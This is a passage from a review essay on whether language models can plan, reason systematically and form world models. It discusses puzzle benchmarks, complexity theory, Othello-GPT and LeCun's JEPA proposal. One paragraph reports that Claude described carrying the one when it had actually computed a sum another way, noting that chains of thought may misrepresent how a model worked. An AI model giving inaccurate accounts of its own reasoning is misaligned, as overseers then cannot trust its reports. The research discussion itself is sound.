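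This planning is modest. It covers one line and involves no chain of actions with preconditions, and the evidence comes from a company that studied its own model with a method that captures only part of the computation. But the finding does refute the claim that a model trained to predict the next token can't look beyond it. The path-star result probably doesn't carry over to poems, because looking ahead helps predict many words in a poem but only one token in the path-star graph. For example, knowing that "rabbit" is coming makes both "hunger" and "starving" easier to predict.

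### What Kambhampati says now

Kambhampati responded to o1 by saying that it is a different kind of system. Valmeekam and colleagues call such models large reasoning models, and describe the change as a move from approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning. They guessed that OpenAI had trained o1 much as Google DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo, with steps in a chain of thought in place of moves on a board. On this view, Kambhampati's argument about ordinary language models still holds.

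He has a good case. GPT-4.1 solved nothing once the names were scrambled, while reasoning models from the same year solved a great deal. This best fits the third outcome, in which builders added what was missing. But they added it by training the same kind of network further and letting it write more. DeepSeek-R1 produces one token at a time and had no planner to call, so the autoregressive design was never the obstacle. Claude 3.5 Haiku picks its rhymes in advance, so "retrieval" was probably too dismissive even for non-reasoning models.

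Kambhampati has also argued for years that chains of thought are less than people make them out to be, according to Marcus's essay *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM. Anthropic found something similar on a small scale. When Claude added 36 and 59, it estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately, but when asked how, it described carrying the one. So a chain of thought may be a poor guide to how a model found its plan. That doesn't affect the scores, because VAL checks only the plan.

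His other objection is harder to answer. A classical planner that fails returns no plan, whereas a language model may return a faulty plan with no sign that it's wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems. For anything dangerous or expensive, someone still has to check the plan before carrying it out, which is why Kambhampati recommends pairing models with verifiers.

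## Can it reason systematically, or does it only match patterns?

Most models did worse on planning problems when the names in them were scrambled, even though scrambling the names doesn't change the problem. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave a general reason to expect this kind of failure in their 1988 article *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think certain combinations of ideas can also think the same ideas recombined, and that nothing about neural networks explains why.

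Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the argument with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". Anyone who understands it also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". This is easy to explain in a symbol system, which stores the first sentence as I(a, b, c), where I is the relation of introducing and a, b and c stand for Ann, Bill and Claire. The system can build I(b, c, a) from the same four parts, using the same rule for combining them. A neural network might store each sentence as a single pattern of activity, in which case understanding the first wouldn't guarantee understanding the second.

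*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion as a dilemma. If networks lack structured symbols, they will fail to recombine parts as people do. If networks have such symbols, they are just one way of building a symbol system. Only the first half predicts that a network will fail at something, and Goodale and Mascarenhas think Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't intend even that prediction. Take a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system could handle all four by storing them as a list, but the list wouldn't explain why everyone who speaks the language can handle all four and never just three. If the argument is only about explaining human minds, a language model's success can't refute it, but the argument also gives no reason to expect a language model to fail.

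The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that a network's representations can have parts too. A network can represent "Ann" as one list of numbers and the role of introducer as another, multiply the two together, do the same for Bill and Claire, and add up the results. The sum records who did what. Smolensky agreed that this takes ingenuity, while symbol systems do it almost automatically. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa questioned whether they do. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he pointed out that a machine built on the symbols "John", "Mary" and "loves" might not be able to represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" unless someone gives it rules that allow both. So a symbol system can lack systematicity, and a network might acquire it through training.

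### Networks trained to recombine

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks learn to combine known words in new ways. They used SCAN, a set of commands such as "walk twice" that the network had to translate into sequences of actions. After training on a random sample of commands, recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, translated over 99% of new commands correctly. But when "jump" appeared in training only on its own, they translated only about 1% of commands like "jump twice" correctly, although the training had included "walk twice" and "run twice".

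Five years later Lake and Baroni described a transformer in *Nature* that they said met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Its design was standard, but they had changed the training. Each training example was a tiny invented language. "Fep" might mean a blue disc, "fep blicket" three blue discs and "kiki" a red disc, and the network had to work out what "kiki blicket" meant. The meanings changed from one example to the next, so memorising them did not help.

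Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. In the test language, one word repeats a colour three times ("thrice"), one puts a colour on both sides of another ("surround"), and one swaps whatever stands on either side of it ("after"). So "red surround blue after blue thrice" means blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. Goodale and Mascarenhas tried this query with every assignment of nonsense words to colours. The network was right 46% of the time, or 70% counting a second way of grouping the words. It answered the same pattern correctly when all three colours were blue. Of 100 random queries, it got 51 right under every assignment and 25 wrong under every assignment.

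It was also limited to the rule lengths in its training data. Every rule in training produced between two and eight discs, and the network couldn't learn a rule that repeated a disc nine times, or even once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any rules of length four, they couldn't reliably repeat a disc four times, although their training had included rules of lengths three and five.

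This network was small and had seen only coloured discs, so its failures don't carry over directly to large language models. GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but it lacked the training that reasoning models get. These failures fit a pattern that Marcus, in his essay for Communications of the ACM, says he has described since 1998: networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. The claim is hard to test on a large language model because nobody knows exactly what that range is.

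### How much can a transformer compute before it answers?

Another argument is based on the limited computation a transformer can do for each token. It produces a token by passing the text once through a fixed number of layers, so a longer problem increases the number of calculations done in parallel but not the number done in sequence.

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first, and somebody swaps cups 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 5, then 1 and 2. The natural way to find the ball is to follow it through the swaps in order. For a thousand swaps, this takes a thousand consecutive steps, but a language model may have only a hundred layers.

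*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) made this precise by proving that whatever a transformer can compute in a single pass belongs to a class of problems called TC0. These are the problems a circuit can solve if its layers can get wider as the input grows but the number of layers stays fixed. Each unit in the circuit counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a threshold, much like the final unit of a perceptron. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have limited precision, and *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends it to far more precision than anyone would use in practice.

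Complexity theorists usually assume that TC0 doesn't include problems like the five cups. If so, no transformer can solve them in a single pass for lists of every length. Under similar assumptions, the same is true of solving systems of linear equations and of planning in general.

But the theorem is about handling lists of every length, and a fixed number of layers might be enough for the lists people actually use. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million, so a hundred layers might be enough for any list that anyone would type in. Merrill and Sabharwal warned that their result applies only to large enough inputs, and that a transformer may solve small cases easily. Training might never produce a network that uses this method, but that failure wouldn't follow from the theorem.

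They also excluded models that read their own output, which is what a model with a chain of thought does. For the five cups, it can write down the ball's position after each swap: 3, 3, 5, 1, 2. Each number depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so no single pass has much to do. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds:

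| Steps written for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| about log n | at most slightly more |
| about n | the five cups, and any other machine with a fixed number of states |
| up to some fixed power of n | exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

These proofs show that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealised transformer, but not that training will find them, and the number of steps can be impractical. Still, the original argument is one of the few cases where a critic can derive "C requires M" from the task itself rather than from how people do it. Long sequential problems require somewhere to keep intermediate results, and a single pass has limited room for them. A chain of thought provides that room, so the theorem has very little bearing on reasoning models.

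### Multiplication and altered school problems

Experiments seemed to support the critics for a while. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. They drew each calculation as a graph of steps and found that accuracy fell as the graph got deeper. They also trained GPT-3 on a very large number of multiplications, and it became almost perfect at the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. They concluded that transformers match pieces of calculations from their training data without learning the general procedure.

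Merrill and Sabharwal cite GPT-4's failure at multiplication as evidence that sequential reasoning is hard for transformers. But multiplying two numbers is in TC0, so their theorem can't explain that failure. The failure to extend to longer numbers is better evidence for pattern matching, at least in a model that answers without the long reasoning that later models learned.

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from a popular school mathematics test into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did a little worse on the new versions, and their scores varied from one set to another. The researchers then added remarks that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The small kiwis still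 count, so he has 190, but some models subtracted five. A pupil might also wonder why the problem mentions size. On problems like this, o1-preview scored 77%, compared with 95% on the original test, and the small model Phi-3-mini fell by 65 percentage points.

### Apple's puzzles

The study that drew the most attention, also from Apple, was *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). It tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger one step at a time: the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, a row of checkers in which two colours must swap places, and a river crossing. In the river crossing, several actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

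Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, and wrote less. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones both kinds fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11.

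Marcus called the result "pretty devastating", though he conceded that many people also fail with eight discs. Mirzadeh told him the argument was that the models' process didn't look logical, since they couldn't follow steps somebody had given them, not that people have no limits.

Critics raised three main objections. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, at first attributed the failures to the output limit. But at about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 discs, so the limit can't explain failure at eight. Lawsen accepted this in a revised version and argued instead that models cut long answers short, as when one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some failures, but it wouldn't cause an illegal move, and Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight discs the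 first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. It still had difficulty at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved discs back and forth without end.

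Lawsen's second objection was correct. A boat for three can't get six or more pairs across under these rules, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve puzzles that have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases, but noted that the models they tested had already failed at three pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable versions. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple had used for three pairs, and it solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version takes many moves but is easy, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such simple routine works.

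The third objection was to the ban on code. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues compared this to a student using software in an exam on integration. The comparison is reasonable, because the program is in many textbooks and a model could have remembered it. But it only defends a claim about a model working without tools, and a system that writes the program and runs it can solve the puzzle.

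So the river-crossing result is now weak evidence, but the Tower of Hanoi result still shows that reasoning models in mid-2025 couldn't reliably write out a few hundred steps of a procedure they knew.

### Missing rules or small slips?

A sudden collapse could come from small errors that compound, as in LeCun's formula, as well as from a limit to the model's understanding. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of getting them all right. A model that gets each move wrong 1% of the time would solve five discs 73% of the time, seven discs 28%, eight discs 8% and nine discs less than 1%. Compounding errors would also explain why the algorithm didn't help, since a model that makes slips while following a procedure gains little from being told it again.

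Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed a better version of this explanation. They assume that attention puts a little weight on irrelevant tokens, that these errors accumulate over a long text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, one for the amount of noise (r) and one for how many kinds of wrong answer compete with the right one. When the second number is 2, the formula simplifies to

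accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. This also looks like a collapse, though nothing special happens at any particular length.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the labels on the discs and told the model how to work out which disc to move at each step. The model only had to follow this method, but its accuracy still fell along the predicted curve. Accuracy on multiplication, one of Dziri's tasks, also fell along the predicted curve.

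A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many declining curves, so the fit alone is weak evidence. Raju and Netrapalli provided better evidence by having the model label each digit with its place in the number, which should make it easier to attend to the right digit. With these labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The million-move solution in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* supports the same conclusion, since voting was enough to remove a small model's slips.

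But slips don't explain every failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition didn't fit the formula at all. Raju and Netrapalli, one of whom works for Gemini's maker, suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, because its results followed the curve again when they told it to use one method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made more than 100 correct moves in the 10-disc puzzle but went wrong within 50 on 12 discs, though a steady rate of slips should give about the same number of correct moves in both. When critics call models unsystematic, they mean this kind of switching between methods when only the size of the problem has changed.

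The closest successor to Apple's study has nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave them to six models from 2025 at increasing levels of difficulty. The models again did well at first and then failed abruptly, but at different points:

| Puzzle | Result |
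|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 4 |
| Measuring water with two jugs | only Gemini 3 Pro passed level 4, and none passed level 5 |
| Satisfying a logical formula | GPT-5 Pro passed every level up to 6, while most models failed from level 3 |
| River crossing | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable, while the others often failed from level 2 |
| Rubik's Cube | only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |

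If each move in the Tower of Hanoi is right with a fixed probability, success collapses sharply as discs are added. Utsho and colleagues explain this themselves, but it contradicts their argument that a system which really reasons should get worse gradually, and that a sudden collapse therefore indicates pattern matching. The uneven results are a better argument, because a model with one general ability to reason shouldn't be the best at logical formulas and fail at level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi, as GPT-5 Pro did. Models seem to learn many procedures, some much more reliably than others.

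Other tests show that these limits have moved quickly. The models Apple tested wrote less as puzzles became too hard for them, but in Blocksworld tests by Bohnet and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro kept writing more as the plans got longer. The best 2026 models also solved all of Cheng and Ling's sliding puzzles.

### Is "reasoning" the wrong word?

Some researchers think that no such result would show that language models reason. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) takes reasoning to mean thinking about something logically and systematically. Højer describes a language model as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. It is trained to reproduce the statistics of text, and this training never requires it to obey logic. Højer would therefore replace "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample.

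The description is correct, but it rules out very little. The chain's "current state" is all the text the model can see, including any chain of thought it has written. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window that holds 100,000 tokens, the chain has 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible states. An ordinary computer running a theorem prover is also a machine whose next state depends only on its current one, and it follows the rules of logic perfectly. Concluding from the description alone that a language model cannot reason would be another case of the redescription fallacy.

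Højer's claim about training is more informative. If nothing forces a model to be consistent, changes to a problem that preserve its logic should affect the model's answers. Højer proposes measuring how far the model's next-token probabilities shift when somebody rewrites a problem in an equivalent form, and how much probability it gives to a conclusion that follows from the premises by a rule of logic. He hadn't yet applied either measure to a model. They would make the dispute much easier to settle, though people wouldn't get perfect scores. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whom Højer cites, showed that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

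The theory doesn't specify how large these effects must be or rule out that they could shrink. The kiwi problems and the scrambled planning problems are rough versions of Højer's first test, and the early results were what he would expect. But the scrambling that made GPT-4.1 fail completely had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

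## Can a system trained on text know how the world works?

A system can follow the rules of logic perfectly and still be ignorant about the world. If it starts from the premise that all teacups bounce, it will validly conclude that a teacup falling off a table will bounce. To predict that the cup will break, it has to know something about teacups and floors, and many critics think that text can't teach it enough about such things.

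### An agent that tries things out in its head

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, gives the most detailed version of this argument and proposes a design that he thinks would do better. He starts by noting that people can cope with situations they have never faced. For example, they know without having to skid that taking a corner too fast would make a car skid. LeCun attributes this ability to a world model that people and animals learn in their first months, mostly by watching.

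In LeCun's proposed agent, a perception module estimates the current state of the world, an "actor" proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module scores those states, and the actor revises its proposal until the predicted cost is low. The agent then carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers have used this method for decades, but LeCun wants the agent to learn its world model from video and other sensory data.

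The trouble with video is that nobody could predict it in full. When a camera pans across a room, even a perfect understanding of rooms won't reveal the pattern on the carpet. LeCun's answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of what comes next and leaves out the pixels. One encoder turns the present, x, into a list of numbers sₓ, and another turns the future, y, into a list s_y. A predictor then estimates the second list from the first, and training reduces the error

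E = D(s_y, Pred(sₓ, z))

where D measures the distance between two lists and z stands for whatever the present leaves open. If x shows a car approaching a fork in the road, the lists might record its position and speed but ignore the trees, and z would be 0 if the car goes left and 1 if it goes right. The encoders could cheat by producing the same numbers for every input, which makes the error zero. Training therefore also has to reward them for keeping information about what they saw.

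LeCun thinks that language models lack anything like this. He wrote that much of common sense is not in any text, so their grasp of it is "very shallow". He also wrote that it was essentially impossible to give such a model a goal on the spot, but people now do this with AI agents every day. In his slides for an April 2026 lecture (LeCun 2026, *World Models*), he still describes agents built on language models as unable to imagine the effects of their actions.

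His other premise, that acting well requires a world model, has some mathematical support. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that if an agent can reliably reach a wide range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its choices alone how its environment responds to actions. The agent must therefore contain that information in some form. But the proof also applies to agents that have no separate module for it and to agents that learned from text. If a language model could reach all those goals, it would have a world model in this sense.

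### What AMI Labs has shown so far

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build systems of this kind. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion. The company has no product yet. Its vice-president Michael Rabbat said in September that it was in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss its plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

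The evidence for the design therefore comes from research, much of it done by LeCun's team at Meta. V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video plus a small amount of data from robots. According to results quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the model correctly named the movement in a short clip 77.3% of the time. It also anticipated what someone in a kitchen would do next better than earlier systems did, but its score for having the right action among its first five guesses was only 39.7%.

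*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a newer system that does better at control than earlier JEPAs. It raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. These results show that the design is improving quickly, but it still fails more than half of the long tasks, and nobody has yet used it to do the things LeCun says language models will never do.

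### A board inside the network

Whether a language model lacks a world model depends on what is inside it. Researchers got their first good answer from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of squares, such as "D3", and the model learned to predict the next one. The training data never stated that there was a board or that the discs had colours.

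The model, Othello-GPT, chose an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. It hadn't memorised the games. Li's group trained a new model without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and it chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time when tested on those games.

The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network that reads a model's internal activity and predicts what is on each square. It got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when it read an untrained network. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so they also altered the activity mid-game until the probe read a particular disc as the opposite colour, then let the model continue. A model unaffected by the change would have made an average of 2.68 errors per position about which moves were legal. This one made 0.12, so it was playing on the altered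 board. The intervention also worked for positions that can't arise in a legal game.

Training on next-token prediction gave the Othello network an internal model of the board, which it had never been shown, and the network relied on that model. This refutes the claim that such training can teach only which tokens tend to follow which. The result is weaker evidence about whether training on text can teach a system how everyday things such as kitchens and roads work. The moves of an Othello game completely determine the board, and random play covers every kind of position, whereas text about the world leaves most things out.

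### Good routes on a bad map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues thought that researchers concluded too easily that a model understood its domain. Their example was a version of Connect Four with a thousand rows. Its columns rarely fill up, so a program that picks columns at random will nearly always make a legal move without keeping any record of the board.

In 2024, researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed legal turns and found working routes between pairs of points they hadn't seen together in training. Using a probe, the researchers could usually identify which junction the taxi had reached from a model's internal activity. By the standards of the Othello study, these results suggest that the models had learned a street map.

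Their own test checked whether a model accepts the same continuations after two routes that end at the same corner. A model with a coherent map should, because the options from that corner are the same. The model trained on shortest routes did so only about one time in ten. When the researchers drew the map its answers implied, it included hundreds of streets that don't exist, some with impossible orientations and some passing over other streets.

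The bad map left the model poor at handling detours. When the researchers forced a random turn at about one step in a hundred, the share of trips that reached their destination fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. This is good evidence for the critics, because the lack of a world model led to a failure that the ordinary scores had not revealed. The model could complete familiar kinds of trip without a coherent map, but it needed one when something unexpected happened, which is when LeCun says a world model is needed.

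However, the failure came from the training data rather than the model's design. Another transformer, trained on random taxi routes, told junctions apart almost perfectly and handled detours well. Likewise, the Othello model trained on random games passed Vafa's test, while one trained on championship games failed it. Experts and efficient drivers make only a small share of the possible moves, so a model can imitate them without learning what the other moves would do. Most text about the world probably has the same gap, since people seldom write down the obvious or describe every way things can go wrong.

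### Orbits without gravity

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts the planets has discovered gravity. They trained a transformer on millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted where the planets would go almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to state the force on each planet. Newton's law makes that force proportional to

m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and r is the distance between them. A model that had used this law to make its predictions should have found the new task easy. Its forces were poor, and when a program searched for the formula that best described them, it found a meaningless one, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

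This is less damning than it sounds, because predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the force behind it. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets correctly about eighty years before Newton published the law of gravity. The law is needed for other problems, such as working out how a rocket would move. Two people who predict the same orbits equally well can therefore have very different world models, and the difference will show up only when they are asked about something other than those orbits.

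The same study gave a few leading language models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, orbit data with some of the forces filled in and asked for the rest. Their answers didn't follow Newton's law either, although the models could all have recited it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap, where models correctly defined a rhyme scheme and then failed to follow it in ways that no person who could define it would. So a language model may have the right model of a domain as text it can repeat or explain, but fall back on rules of thumb when it has to act.

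Vafa's group also used this method to test Othello again. A model tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the discs were different. Li's probe had shown that the model represented the whole board, but when learning something new, the model most readily used the part that mattered for predicting the next token.

"Does it have a world model?" is therefore too crude a question. We can ask separately whether the information is present, whether the model uses it, whether it is consistent, and whether it helps with new tasks. Othello-GPT passes the first two tests, and the taxi model trained on shortest routes passes the first but fails the third. LeCun's claim requires models to fail all four tests however much text they are trained on, and these experiments are not evidence for a claim that general.

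### How much has a four-year-old seen?

LeCun's best-known argument for sensory data is a comparison between the text a language model trains on and what a young child has seen. He gave it on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 and in the 2026 slides, with different figures:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, in tokens | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Training text, in bytes | 2 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹³ |
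| Optic nerves, bytes per second | 20 million | 2 million |
| Hours awake by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Child's vision, in bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |
| Vision divided by text | 58 | 1.3 |

The arithmetic is right both times. Sixteen thousand hours is 57.6 million seconds, and multiplying by the nerve's rate gives the totals. But the child's data has gone from 58 times the model's to 1.3 times. LeCun divided his estimate of the optic nerves' rate by ten, tripled the amount of text and raised the size of a token by half, which together reduce the ratio by a factor of 45 (10 × 3 × 1.5). The lower nerve rate is more believable. In 2006 a team led by Kristin Koch estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or 2.5 million bytes a second for two eyes.

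LeCun's conclusion has stayed the same while his figures have changed. In 2024 he argued that nobody could build a world model by predicting words because "there's just not enough information there". In an interview reported by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he gave new figures of about 100 terabytes each for a child and a language model, and said they show that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. They don't show this, because if the two amounts are about the same, the amount can't be what is wrong with text. He needs to argue that text is the wrong kind of data, which counting bytes doesn't help him do.

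Bytes are a poor measure of what somebody can learn. Fridman objected in 2024 that language is already compressed. Babies take about nine months to grasp that unsupported objects fall, as LeCun said in his September 2026 keynote at the ECCV computer vision conference. At LeCun's rates, nine months of looking comes to about 20 trillion bytes, while the sentence "Unsupported objects fall" takes 24. The baby also learns things the sentence leaves out, such as a sense of how fast things drop and what a stack of bricks looks like just before it topples. But most of the bytes the baby sees are nearly the same as the ones a moment earlier.

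People who are blind from birth receive none of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data and grow up as intelligent as anyone else. This is evidence against the idea that visual data is what matters. It isn't evidence that text is enough, because blind people can still touch things, hear and move around.

LeCun's own work also suggests that seeing as much as a child sees is not enough for a machine to learn what a child knows. His team's V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, about as many hours as 62 four-year-olds have been awake, yet it learned far less about the world than any one of them. According to LeCun's slides, people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half-hour, which is roughly one four-year-old's waking life. If that much video were enough, somebody would have solved the problem by now. Children also push things to see what happens, and they are probably born with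 some useful structure.

### Text that agrees with pictures

Some evidence that text carries information about the physical world comes from LeCun himself. In October 2026, he and Randall Balestriero put online *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAS*, which compared text models with DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images. For each picture and its caption, the study checked whether the ten pictures most similar to it in the vision model matched the ten captions most similar to its caption in the text model. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports that a small model in the study represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size.

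A JEPA with 109 million parameters agreed with the vision model more closely than any of the language models tested, including one with 72 billion. On another test, the JEPA ranked the right caption for a picture first 24.6% of the time, compared with 13.5% for a small language model.

Readers took this as a victory for LeCun, and it is one for his training method. But the winning model was also trained only on text, the captions of 940 million images, and it sorted scenes much as a system that has seen them does. That makes it harder to argue that words don't contain this much visual structure. Captions are unusually concrete, though, and knowing which scenes look alike is very different from knowing what will happen if you pull out the bottom box.

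The leading language models now train on images as well, but LeCun thinks this doesn't solve their problems. In 2024 he called the existing ways of adding vision "basically hacks", and he wrote in his slides that generative models based on tokens "simply do not work" on continuous, noisy data such as video. World Labs, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, is betting that he is wrong. Its *Atlas* (2026) introduces a partly autoregressive model trained on text, images, video and 3D scenes together. The model can generate up to a minute of video while keeping the scene consistent in three dimensions, and the company reports that it keeps improving with more computing power. These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim. The model could still fail at what he cares about most, though, since a convincing video of a falling cup may get the physics wrong.

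Models with vision do have striking weaknesses. *PhysCount* (2026) tests whether they can distinguish the number of things that appear in a picture from the number physically there, which differ when there is a mirror in the room, for instance. People averaged 97.1 out of 100, Gemini 3.7 Flash 36.5 and GPT-6 Astra 20.8. Astra's low score needn't mean that it lacks a world model, because it struggles to count even what it can see, and a better understanding of physics wouldn't fix that. Its count was off by 3.0 when it only had to count appearances and by about 2.7 when it had to count physical things. *FireWorldBench* (2026) is closer to LeCun's complaint. It tests models on the behaviour of simulated fires, where heat, smoke and air all affect one another, and it found no model that was robustly good at this.

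### A dictionary for someone who speaks no language

A world model represents things in the world, which raises the question of how words get connected to those things. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where looking up one string of symbols leads only to other strings. Someone who already speaks a language might manage it, as codebreakers do, but a person with no first language would go from string to string without ever learning what any of them meant. Harnad concluded that at least some symbols must get their meaning from the senses. If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in this way, a learner can get "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

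As it stands, Harnad's argument is about meaning. He allowed that a system might manipulate symbols well enough for us to interpret them, but objected that the meaning would be in our heads and not in the system. Accepting this gives a critic no reason to expect the system to get any particular question wrong.

Harnad has since made a claim about capability too, in *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, an exchange with a colleague and with ChatGPT. He predicts that one can't start with a language model and attach its words to the world afterwards. He argues that a robot must first learn roughly a thousand categories by dealing with things directly, such as which mushrooms to eat, and can then learn the rest from definitions. Until it has learned those first categories, a language model in its head would be "as useless as a bible to a baby". The colleague thought this showed a lack of imagination,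 because a chatbot could learn to see and handle objects later and connect what it learned to what it already knew about words.

The evidence supports the colleague's view. In 2022 Jack Merullo and colleagues took a vision model and a separate language model trained on text, froze both, and trained only a linear map that converts the vision model's output into input for the language model. The language model could then caption pictures and answer questions about them. Such a simple conversion would not have worked if the language model had organised its words in a way that had nothing to do with how things look. Harnad could correctly reply that the vision model had done the sensory learning, but the language model didn't have to start again from a thousand grounded words.

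Experiments described in *Agentic Large Language Models* suggest why this works. In one, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that text-only models arrange colour words roughly as people perceive the colours. In another, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a small world made of text characters and a few examples of what "left" or "north" meant in it. The model then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers rotated the whole world. It failed when they scrambled the meanings so that the directions were no longer consistent with one another. Training on text had taught the model how the words relate to one another, so it needed only a few examples to apply all of them to a new world. The robot-control system SayCan is a practical example of the help that Harnad said would not come.

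### What the octopus was missing

Bender and Koller argue that a language model can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions that people use them to communicate. The training data includes the expressions but not the intentions, so they argue that the model can't learn how the two are related.

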